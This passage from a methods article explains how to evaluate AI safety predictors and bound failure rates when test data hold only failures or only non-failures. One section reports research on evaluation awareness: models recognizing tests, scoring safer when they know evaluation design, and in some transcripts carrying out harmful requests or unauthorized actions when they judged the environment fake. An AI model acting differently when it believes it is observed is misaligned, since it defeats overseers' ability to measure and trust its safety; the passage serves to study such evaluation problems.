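Dividing by the share of cases flagged gives more weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the predictor flags few cases. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how unbalanced the data are. Average precision suits a team that can review only the highest-scoring runs. If a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm, the important mistakes are failures with low scores, and average precision gives these the least weight.

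Su and colleagues defend average precision on similar grounds. Two medical tests can have the same AUROC even though one finds many more cases among its highest-scoring patients, and average precision is higher for that test. So their defense holds when failures are rare and people act on the top of the ranking. By the second formula, a random score has an average precision of q, because its false alarm rate equals the share flagged and the ratio is therefore 1. The average precision of a predictor that beats chance must then lie in an interval of width 1 − q, which near saturation is narrow. At q = 99%, it runs from 0.99 to 1.

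McDermott and colleagues simulated a test set with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but picking by average precision improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. A developer who tunes a safety predictor by average precision on a mixture of strong and weak attacks could likewise end up with one that works well mainly on the strong ones.

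### F1 and the predictor that flags everything

A predictor that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, so its F1 is

F1 of flagging everything = 2q / (1 + q)

This is 0.02 at q = 1%, 0.67 at q = 50%, 0.974 at q = 95% and 1 when every case is a failure. A useful predictor can score lower. Sameni's general formula for the F-score reduces to

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + ((1 − q)/q) × false alarm rate)

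At q = 95%, a predictor with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.946, which is 0.028 lower than the F1 from flagging every case. The predictor clears 95% of the safe cases and flagging everything clears none, but false alarms barely affect F1 at this q because the factor (1 − q)/q is only 0.053.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, as a detector of ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. Its baselines include flagging every case. The main metric is AUROC, and F1 is reported separately. Median F1 was 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.822 at a threshold fitted to labeled cases, although the ranking of the cases was the same. F1 depends on the threshold as well as the predictor, and near saturation the threshold that maximizes F1 is often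 the one that flags every case.

### What remains of the Brier score

Analysts often use the Brier score for predictors that give probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (Park and Lee, 2026, *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*), so lower is better. The score is still defined when every outcome is the same, so it can seem to avoid the problem.

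To see what it measures, sort the cases into groups that share the same predicted probability. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the cases, with prediction fₖ and observed failure rate oₖ, and let o be the overall failure rate. Within the group, a share oₖ of cases has a squared error of (1 − fₖ)² and the rest have fₖ². The group's average is

oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over groups, it equals the total variance o(1 − o) minus the variance between groups. This gives

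Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum, called reliability, measures calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups' failure rates differ from the overall rate, so it is larger when the predictor separates risky cases from safe ones. The final term, uncertainty, depends only on the data.

For example, suppose a predictor assigns a failure probability of 0.8 to 50 prompts, of which 40 fail, and 0.4 to another 50, of which 10 fail. Reliability is 0.02, because the second group fails half as often as predicted. Resolution is 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.18.

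If every case is a failure, oₖ and o are all 1, so resolution and uncertainty are both zero and the Brier score is the average of (1 − fₖ)². Suppose the predictor in Example A gave a probability of 0.9 to the 50 prompts it flagged and 0.5 to the other 10. Its Brier score is 0.05. A constant prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01, and a constant prediction of 1 scores 0, the best possible. In Example B, a constant prediction of 0 scores best. Telling cases apart can't improve on the best constant prediction in either example, because the outcomes don't differ.

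Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, is also lowest for a constant prediction of 1 when every outcome is a failure. One later non-failure would add a squared error of 1 to that prediction's Brier sum and make its log loss infinite.

Near saturation, a low Brier score mostly reflects low uncertainty. When the observed failure rate o is 95%, a constant prediction of 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than the 0.18 in the example above, even though it provides no discrimination. The analyst should compare the score with o(1 − o), the score of a constant prediction at the observed failure rate. Some reports express this comparison as 1 − Brier/(o(1 − o)), which is undefined for single-class data.

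In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Jev's average probability differed from a benchmark's failure rate by a median of 0.125, while its median AUROC was 0.905. A Brier score computed on single-class data would be worse because of the error in Jev's average probability, but it wouldn't reflect how well Jev ranks failures above successes.

### What the software returns

Whether an analyst notices the problem depends partly on the software. In older versions of scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library for Python, the AUROC function stopped with the error "Only one class present in y_true", as quoted in a GitHub user report, *Error in Model Training*. According to the release notes for *Version 1.6* (2024), the function now returns "not a number" and gives a warning. An evaluation that used to crash can now run to the end, and anyone who has switched off warnings will see only a missing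 value. The function's reference page, *roc_auc_score*, does not mention single-class data.

Average precision is easier to misread. Scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous threshold, then adds up the products. If every case is a failure, each precision is 1 and the increases in recall add up to 1, so the score is 1.0, which looks like an ordinary result. With no failures, recall is 0/0 and the formula has no value. The documentation page does not specify what the function returns in that case, so an analyst should test the installed version on labels that are all zero before trusting any stored results. The equivalent function in yardstick, an R package for model metrics, warns that there are no event cases and that "results will be meaningless".

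A safer habit is to count the failures and non-failures before calling any metric, and to print both counts next to the result.

### Averages over folds and data sets

A single average precision of exactly 1 would mislead few readers if it appeared next to a count of zero non-failures, but averaging over cross-validation folds can hide such values. Cross-validation divides the cases into parts called folds, fits the predictor on all but one fold, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. With 19 failures, one non-failure and five folds of four cases, four folds contain only failures, so each has an average precision of 1 however the predictor ranks its cases. If the predictor ranks the non-failure first in the remaining fold, average precision there is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64. The mean over the five folds is then 0.93, even though the predictor got every available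 comparison between a failure and a non-failure wrong.

In the same folds, AUROC is undefined in four and 0 in the fifth. An ordinary mean is undefined, and a mean that skips missing values uses three pairs from a single fold. Filling the gaps with Byrne's conventional value of 1/2 gives a mean of 0.4. A perfect predictor would get 0.6, so the worst and best possible predictors would both look close to chance. Stratified folds, which keep the share of failures equal across folds, can't help because there is only one non-failure.

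Boyd and colleagues recommend merging the predictions from all folds and calculating the metric once if scores from different folds are comparable. Otherwise, they prefer to average their rescaled version of the metric across folds, although it is undefined for single-class folds. With a safety predictor fitted elsewhere, the analyst needs no folds and can score all the cases together. Even with enough cases of both classes, the spread of fold scores is a poor measure of uncertainty. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that the folds share much of their training data, so their scores are correlated.

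Averages over data sets have the same weakness. Suppose a predictor guesses at random on ten benchmarks, of which four contain only failures and six are evenly split. Its mean average precision is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70, which looks like moderate skill. Boyd and colleagues found that the minimum possible average precision varied widely across a standard set of prediction tasks about films. It was 0.31 for a task with about 50% positives and close to zero for one with about 5%.

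Data sets with only a handful of cases in one class add noise to an average score instead of a fixed bonus. *Position* (2026), a critique of evaluations of heart-recording models, examined a benchmark in which one label had a single positive test case and two others had three each. A method called MERL had the highest mean AUROC over all the labels. Removing the four labels with fewer than ten positive cases put a different method, KED, first.

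### Bootstrap intervals

Analysts often put a confidence interval around a metric by bootstrapping. They draw n cases with replacement from the n in the test set, recalculate the metric, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results. With 19 failures and one non-failure, each draw misses the non-failure with probability 19/20, so a whole resample misses it with probability

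(1 − 1/20)²⁰ = 0.358

About 36% of the resamples therefore contain only one class. Adding more failures does not reduce this share, because the chance that a resample misses any particular case approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Park and Lee give the same figure as the limiting share of cases that a resample omits.

Average precision is 1 in every resample that contains only failures, so the upper end of its interval is 1 even for the worst possible ranking. AUROC is undefined in those resamples, so its interval is computed from the other 64%. If the non-failure ranks first, AUROC is 0 in all of these, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval has zero width because every failure is compared with the same non-failure, so the width is not evidence of certainty.

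An outcome-stratified bootstrap draws failures and non-failures separately, so every resample has the original number of each. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) uses this method to test monitors that predict when a robot will fail. The method prevents undefined values, but if there is only one non-failure, every resample contains that same case, so the bootstrap can't show how the result would change with a different one. If several cases come from the same prompt or scenario, the resampling also has to account for that, as Guo and colleagues do by resampling whole groups of items that share a source.

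### A minimum of five cases per class

Two 2026 evaluations set a minimum number of cases for each outcome. Guo and colleagues excluded six of their 44 benchmarks because the smaller class had fewer than five cases, and they reported medians over the other 38. One of the six was AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. It produced too few non-failures to score.

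Li and colleagues report a score only when there are at least five successful and five failed robot runs, and otherwise print "n/a". They compare monitors at fixed points in time, using only the runs still in progress, so a task can have enough runs of each outcome at one point and too few at another. On a task in which a robot pushes a chair, one monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over complete runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, so it needs both outcomes. A quarter of the way through the time limit, too few runs of one outcome were still in progress, so the table gives no score.

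Five cases are enough to make single-class resamples rare. In a test set of 20, the share of bootstrap resamples without a non-failure falls from 36% with one non-failure to 12% with two, 4% with three and 0.3% with five. They are not enough for a precise estimate. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a rough upper limit for the standard error of AUROC:

standard error ≲ 1 / (2√N)

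where N is the number of cases in the smaller class. With five cases the limit is 0.22, so an observed AUROC of 0.8 would be compatible with guessing. The researchers set their own thresholds at 40 cases, for a standard error of about 0.08, and 150 cases, for about 0.04.

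## Estimating the failure rate and the one error rate that remains

Single-class data fall below any such minimum, but they still allow an estimate of the failure rate and of either the recall or the false alarm rate. Each estimate needs an interval, because 300 clean runs do not mean that the agent never fails.

### An exact bound on the failure rate

The probability of a clean result in n independent cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as the failure rate p grows, so we can rule out any p that would make a clean result too improbable. With 5% as the limit, the largest p that remains is the solution of

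(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 300 runs in Example B, it is 0.99%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were above 0.99%, fewer than one in 20 test sets of this size would come out clean. Example A works the same way with the outcomes swapped. Sixty prompts without a non-failure put the non-failure rate at 4.9% or less, so the failure rate is at least 95.1%.

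The bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It follows from taking logarithms, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Cases, none of which fail | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to Clopper and Pearson's exact interval of 1934 and to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), the 1983 paper stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

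Reports should give the confidence level and say whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. Many software functions return a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. With that interval, the upper bound in Example B is 1.22% and the lower bound in Example A is 94.0%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which measures how often language models get simple math problems wrong, gives an upper bound of 5.3 per million for cases with no failures in a million evaluations. That figure matches a two-sided 99% interval, while the one-sided 95% bound for the same data would be 3.0 per million.

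The other end of the interval carries no information. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact method returns a lower bound of zero when no output in the sample is harmful. Example B is therefore compatible with an agent that never fails, and Example A is likewise compatible with a model that always fails. The upper bound also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.99%, because that claim requires a Bayesian prior.

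Ruling out a lower failure rate takes many more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but that 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. She also asks how strongly a clean result favors one possible rate over another. The clean result in Example B is 4.5 times as probable under a failure rate of 0.5% as under 1%, but only 1.2 times as probable under 0.05% as under 0.1%. The 300 runs are therefore decent evidence that a 1% failure rate has halved, but almost no evidence that a 0.1% rate has.

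### Why the usual error bar has zero width

The most common confidence interval for a proportion uses the normal approximation:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

If the observed rate is 0 or 1, the product under the root is zero, so the interval has zero width. For Example B, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 300 runs had proved the failure rate is exactly zero. Three clean runs would give the same interval. The formula estimates the spread of future outcomes from the spread of the observed ones, which is zero here. Bootstrapping has the same flaw, because every resample of 300 non-failures also consists of 300 non-failures.

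Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, generated test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. It did worse on smaller test sets, and the bootstrap was also unreliable. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true accuracy at close to the intended rate at every size. The exact interval was wider than necessary.

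The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all accuracies, and it is far larger near saturation. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 37% of test sets with 100 cases contain no failures. The normal interval for each of those sets is a single point at zero, so the interval misses the true rate at least that often.

Wilson's interval avoids the collapse with a small change. It uses the spread that a candidate rate p would produce, instead of the observed spread, and keeps every p that satisfies

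|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the observed rate is zero, squaring both sides and solving for p gives a Wilson upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84). For Example B this is 1.26%, close to the 1.22% from the two-sided exact interval, so the choice between them matters little here. Both are far better than the normal approximation.

### Correcting for a judge that misses failures

These bounds apply to the rate of failure labels, which can differ from the true failure rate. Let t again be the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures. A true failure rate of p produces failure labels at a rate of at least t × p, so dividing the upper bound on the label rate by t gives an upper bound on p. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the bound in Example B rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. If it catches 10%, the bound rises to 9.9%.

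In Example A, the analyst has to account for f, the judge's false alarm rate, by dividing the 4.9% upper bound on the non-failure rate by 1 − f. The lower bound on the model's failure rate is then 93.9% if f = 20%, but only 51% if f = 90%.

The judge's recall, t, must also be estimated. Suppose the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures. An analyst can split the 5% allowance for error equally between the label rate and t. Based on the 300 clean labels, the label rate is then at most 1.22%, and based on the 40 failures caught out of 50, t is at least 66%. Dividing the first bound by the second gives an upper bound of 1.84% on the failure rate, which holds with at least 95% confidence if the known failures resemble those in the test.

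For ordinary data, the standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which solves the earlier formula for the expected observed rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and provides an interval that allows for uncertainty in both t and f. It works poorly on a zero count, because the estimate becomes −f/(t − f), which is zero when f = 0 and negative when 0 < f < t. If the judge in Example B caught 40 of 50 known failures and raised no alarm on 50 known non-failures, the interval runs from 0% to 3.1%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about f, although a judge that flagged none of the 300 runs can hardly have a high false alarm rate on them. The simple division gives a tighter bound here.

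A measured failure rate cannot be usefully corrected for missed failures if the judge may be missing all of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The 95% Wilson interval for the gate's recall runs from 0% to 14.3%. The correction divides by recall, so if recall may be zero, the true defect rate has no upper bound below 100%.

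In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes or quality scores to the gate. The gate reacted only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. Before trusting a clean record, a tester should put some known failures through the entire pipeline, not just through the judge.

### Three hundred runs or thirty scenarios

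The 0.99% bound in Example B assumes that the 300 runs are independent. If runs of the same scenario always have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 30, the number of scenarios, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the results of giving a model the same prompts many times with unchanged settings. The estimated failure rate was close to zero after a few samples and leveled off only after more, so repeated runs reveal failures that a single run would miss, though fewer than the same number of new scenarios would.

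Survey statisticians express this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs of a scenario are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Putting this number into the exact formula gives a quick bound. Kaur calls that a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which every scenario has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. For 30 scenarios with ten clean runs each, the two methods give the following upper bounds:

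| Correlation ρ | Effective cases | Quick bound | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The analyst can't tell from Example B which row applies. Estimating ρ requires comparing how much outcomes vary within scenarios and between them, and these outcomes don't vary at all. A failure rate of zero fits the data perfectly for every value of ρ, so the likelihood is as flat in ρ as it was in the slope. Clustered standard errors, a common adjustment for grouped data, don't help either, because they are calculated from deviations from the mean, which are all zero here. An estimate of ρ has to come from elsewhere, for example from a weaker agent that fails in some runs of the same scenarios. Without such an estimate, the cautious choice is to report 9.5%.

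A failure rate also depends on what the report counts as a case. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is the one that concerns users, can't be calculated. Similarly, a red-team expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last answer has, by Kaur's count, run one trial. Among nine public disclosures by AI developers, she found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information needed to correct for clustering.

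Sometimes the number of independent cases is tiny. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains why it withheld the full results of a test for extreme behavior such as blackmail. One reason was that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Even if the model had passed every variant, three independent cases would only put the failure rate below 63%. The other reason was that the model often remarked that it was probably in a test.

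### Cases unlike those in the test

An upper bound applies only to the kinds of cases that the test sampled. Kaur shows that a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test to deployment, because all the failures could occur on inputs that the test almost never includes. For instance, suppose the 30 scenarios leave out a kind of task that makes up 20% of an agent's real work. The bound of 0.99% applies to the other 80%, but the agent might fail on every task of the missing kind, so the overall bound is 0.8 × 0.99% + 20% = 20.8%.

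Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test sets resemble real attacks.

Test recognition is harder to deal with, because a model may behave differently in a test even if the request is identical to a real one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who searched the transcripts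 for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognize a test or know about tests. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) fine-tuned three families of models on documents describing typical features of evaluations, and the models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* covers an experiment that suppressed a model's internal features associated with suspecting a test. The model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more, although the speaker regards the causal question as partly open.

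Other results are weaker or point the other way. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply with harmful requests more readily if the consequences do not seem real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives examples of both good and bad behavior when the model appeared to suspect a test. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into text. In some transcripts, the activations suggested that the model thought the scenario was a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, they suggested that it thought the environment was fake, and it carried out a harmful request or an unauthorized action. Most of these transcripts came from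 an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common either pattern is.

Recognition can therefore make a test's failure rate too low or too high. The clean runs in Example B may overstate the agent's safety, and some of the 60 failures in Example A might not have happened with a real user. Removing the affected runs would require a reliable way to identify them. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a special symbol whenever it recognized a test, but not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations with linear probes and two other techniques, and none was reliable.

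### Recall from failures, false alarms from non-failures

The same interval methods apply to the predictor's error rates. The 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 91% for its recall of 50/60 in Example A, and 3.1% to 8.1% for its false alarm rate of 15/300 in Example B.

The second interval also assumes independent runs, but the analyst can check this assumption because flags vary between runs even though every outcome is the same. Suppose all 15 flags came from two scenarios, one with ten flagged runs and the other with five. The standard error calculated from the 30 scenario averages would be about three times the one calculated by treating the 300 runs as independent.

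An observed false alarm rate of zero needs an upper bound, just as an observed failure rate of zero does. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applied a detection rule to a control group of 20 components and got no false detections. It reported an upper bound of 13.9%, below its preset limit of 20%. Counting each component separately under each test condition gave 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and treated the count of 54 as descriptive.

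As the die example showed, flagging 83% of prompts at random gives the same expected recall as in Example A. The interval from 72% to 91% can't rule out random flagging, because it describes how precisely the test measured recall, not how recall compares with the false alarm rate.

Comparing two predictors on the same failures has the same weakness. Suppose a second predictor flags only 40 of the 60 prompts in Example A. Its recall is lower, but its false alarm rate might be 1% while the first predictor's is 70%. Lowering the second predictor's threshold could raise its recall to 83% or more with few added false alarms. All-failure data can rank predictors fairly only if their thresholds already give them the same false alarm rate on a separate set of non-failures.

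Public leaderboards face this problem with guardrails, which are classifiers that screen requests for harmful content. HiveTrace's leaderboard has explicit rules for data sets with only one class. It reports recall and the miss rate if all requests are unsafe, and the false alarm rate and the share of requests correctly passed if all are safe. The main score for a data set is the harmonic mean of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, which requires both classes. HiveTrace acknowledges that it publishes neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. Sample size also matters for a perfect result. At 95% confidence, a guardrail with no false alarms on 20 safe requests could have a true false alarm rate of up to 13.9%, compared with 0.15% for one with none on 2,000.

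HiveTrace also averages each error rate over the data sets in a group and plots every guardrail by its two averages. A guardrail's recall can then come from one collection of requests and its false alarm rate from another. If we did this with Examples A and B, the predictor would have a recall of 83%, a false alarm rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.89. These numbers are misleading if the two collections differ in other ways. A classifier that recognized only the red team's writing style would do just as well, but it would fail to separate the red team's successful prompts from its unsuccessful ones.

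### Setting a threshold from one class

Non-failures alone are enough to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. Suppose the predictor gives each of 300 non-failures a score, and the analyst decides to flag any new case that scores above the 15th highest of them. If the new case is also a non-failure and is exchangeable with the others, meaning that all 301 scores are equally likely to appear in any order, it has the same chance of taking each of the 301 ranks. It gets a flag only if it ranks among the top 15, so

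probability of a false alarm ≤ 15/301 = 4.98%

With ties, the probability can only be lower. In general, a threshold at the kth highest of n scores limits the false alarm rate to k/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. This limit applies to the average rate over all the sets of 300 non-failures the analyst might have drawn. For about one set in 20, the threshold's actual false alarm rate is above 7.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate for this particular threshold is no more than 5%, the analyst has to use the ninth highest score instead of the 15th.

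Example B does not meet the condition because ten runs of one scenario probably have similar scores, so a run from a new scenario is not exchangeable with them. One solution is to take the highest score from each of the 30 scenarios and set the threshold at the largest. If the scenarios are exchangeable, at most 1/31, or 3.2%, of new scenarios without failures will produce a flag in any of ten runs. Test recognition can also break the condition if it changes the scores of harmless runs.

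None of this guarantees anything about recall. If real failures score lower than harmless runs, the threshold will flag almost none of the failures.

With all-failure data, the analyst can instead set the threshold to limit missed failures. If the analyst flags every case that scores at least as high as the third-lowest of the 60 failures in Example A, the predictor will miss a new failure with a probability of at most 3/61, or 4.9%. Recall is then at least 95% on average, but the false alarm rate is unknown and could be 100% if every harmless prompt also scores above the threshold.

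### Claims that one class can refute

Single-class data can disprove some claims about a predictor, even though they can't show that it works. One unflagged failure disproves the claim that the predictor flags every failure, and Example A has ten. One flagged non-failure disproves the claim that it never raises a false alarm. Either conclusion depends on the case being labeled correctly, so someone should read the case first.

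Checking a claim about a rate requires a calculation. If a developer claims a recall of 95%, the predictor should miss about three of the 60 failures in Example A, and the probability that it misses ten or more is less than one in 1,000. Either the claim is false or these prompts differ from the developer's. A claimed recall of 85% would be consistent with the results, since it lies well inside the interval from 72% to 91%.

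The same kind of test works for predicted probabilities. If a forecaster gave every run in Example B a 2% chance of failure, the expected number of failures would be six. If the 300 runs are independent, the probability of seeing none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%, so the forecast was probably too high. But if runs of the same scenario always agree, that probability is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, and the forecast could well be right.

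## Fitting a penalized logistic regression and reading its output

When logistic regression gives infinite estimates, the usual advice is to add a penalty to the likelihood. The best-known penalty, Firth's method, always gives finite estimates. For the 60 failures in Example A, it gives an odds ratio of 4.8, which would normally mean that a flag raises the odds of failure almost fivefold, but here depends only on how many prompts the predictor flagged. Firth's method works well on many other data sets where ordinary logistic regression gives infinite estimates, as long as both outcomes occur.

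### Separation

Infinite estimates come from a pattern called separation, which Albert and Anderson defined in 1984. In the version that Kosmidis and Firth give, each case i has a row of numbers xᵢ, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the predictor values. The data are completely separated if some set of weights γ satisfies

γ·xᵢ > 0 for every failure and γ·xᵢ < 0 for every non-failure

Separation is quasi-complete if a linear combination of the predictors separates the two outcomes only when some cases are allowed to lie on the boundary. A two-by-two table with one empty cell is an example. Albert and Anderson proved that at least one maximum likelihood estimate is infinite if separation is complete or quasi-complete, and that all are finite otherwise.

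*Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (Eck and Geyer, 2018) uses a textbook example with eight cases. The outcome is 0 at predictor values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and 1 at 60, 70, 80 and 90. An intercept of −50 and a slope of 1 separate the two outcomes. The estimated slope is infinite, so the fitted probability jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 40 and 60. Eck and Geyer's confidence intervals show that the probability is almost certainly low at 10 and high at 90, which establishes the direction of the effect, but they don't show where the probability rises.

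Single-class data don't determine even that, because the intercept alone completely separates them, whatever the predictor's values are. In Example A, a weight of 1 for the intercept and 0 for the predictor makes γ·xᵢ equal to 1 for every case. This puts every failure on the correct side, and there are no non-failures to misclassify. In Example B, an intercept weight of −1 separates the data in the same way. In Eck and Geyer's example, the likelihood is higher for large positive slopes, whereas in Example A it is flat in the slope.

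In *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2026) recommend dealing with separation by leaving out the cases that the limiting model predicts perfectly, because those cases carry no information about the coefficients that remain finite. In Example A the limiting model predicts all 60 prompts perfectly, so this remedy would leave no data.

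The data still give a one-sided bound on each group's failure rate. All 50 flagged prompts failed, so their failure rate is at least 94.2% with 95% confidence. All 10 unflagged prompts failed too, so theirs is at least 74.1% with the same confidence, and either group could have the higher rate.

### How Firth's penalty keeps estimates finite

Firth's method maximizes

ℓ*(α, β) = ℓ(α, β) + ½ log |XᵀWX|

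where X is the table of all the rows xᵢ, W is a diagonal matrix with the values pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the bars denote a determinant. The added term is the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior, a standard default prior in Bayesian statistics. Firth proposed it in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates in small samples.

For a flag, the determinant is simple. If the predictor flags n₁ cases, which fail with probability p₁, and leaves n₀ unflagged, which fail with probability p₀, then

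|XᵀWX| = n₁p₁(1 − p₁) × n₀p₀(1 − p₀)

If either probability approaches 0 or 1, this product approaches zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood ℓ can't offset this, because it never exceeds zero. So the penalized likelihood has its maximum at finite coefficients.

Kosmidis and Firth extend this argument to any number of predictors. They show that the determinant goes to zero along any path on which a coefficient becomes infinite, provided that no column of X is a linear combination of the others. Ogawa and Tomo (2023), in *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models*, found that the proof lacked a bound that holds in all directions at once. They supply one that shrinks exponentially with distance from the origin. Beyond some distance, the penalized likelihood is therefore lower than it is at the origin, so the maximum must lie within that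 distance.

Neither proof depends on the outcomes, so Firth's method gives a finite slope for any set of zeros and ones, including 60 ones. A finite slope is therefore not evidence that the outcomes contain information about the predictor.

To find the maximum, the software solves one equation for each coefficient r. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, write it as

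Σ [yᵢ − pᵢ + hᵢ(½ − pᵢ)] xᵢᵣ = 0

Ordinary maximum likelihood has only the yᵢ − pᵢ part. The leverage hᵢ measures how strongly case i can influence the fit, and the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. Puhr and colleagues interpret the extra term as invented data. Each real case gets two copies with the same predictor values, one that fails and one that does not, each weighted hᵢ/2. When a single flag is the only predictor, these copies add half a case to each cell of the two-by-two table.

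### A basketball team without a win

Kosmidis and Firth illustrate the method with 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season. In their model, the log-odds that one team beats another equal the difference between the two teams' abilities. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated ability was minus infinity. R's standard fitting function gave no warning and reported an ability of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. Taken literally, this would mean no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. Firth's method gave a finite ability and a usable standard error.

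The 76ers' own record has only one outcome, like Example A. But the other teams both won and lost, and their games show how strong the 76ers' opponents were. Seventeen losses to those opponents put the 76ers near the bottom. The 76ers' estimate is low because of the game results, and the penalty affects only how low it is.

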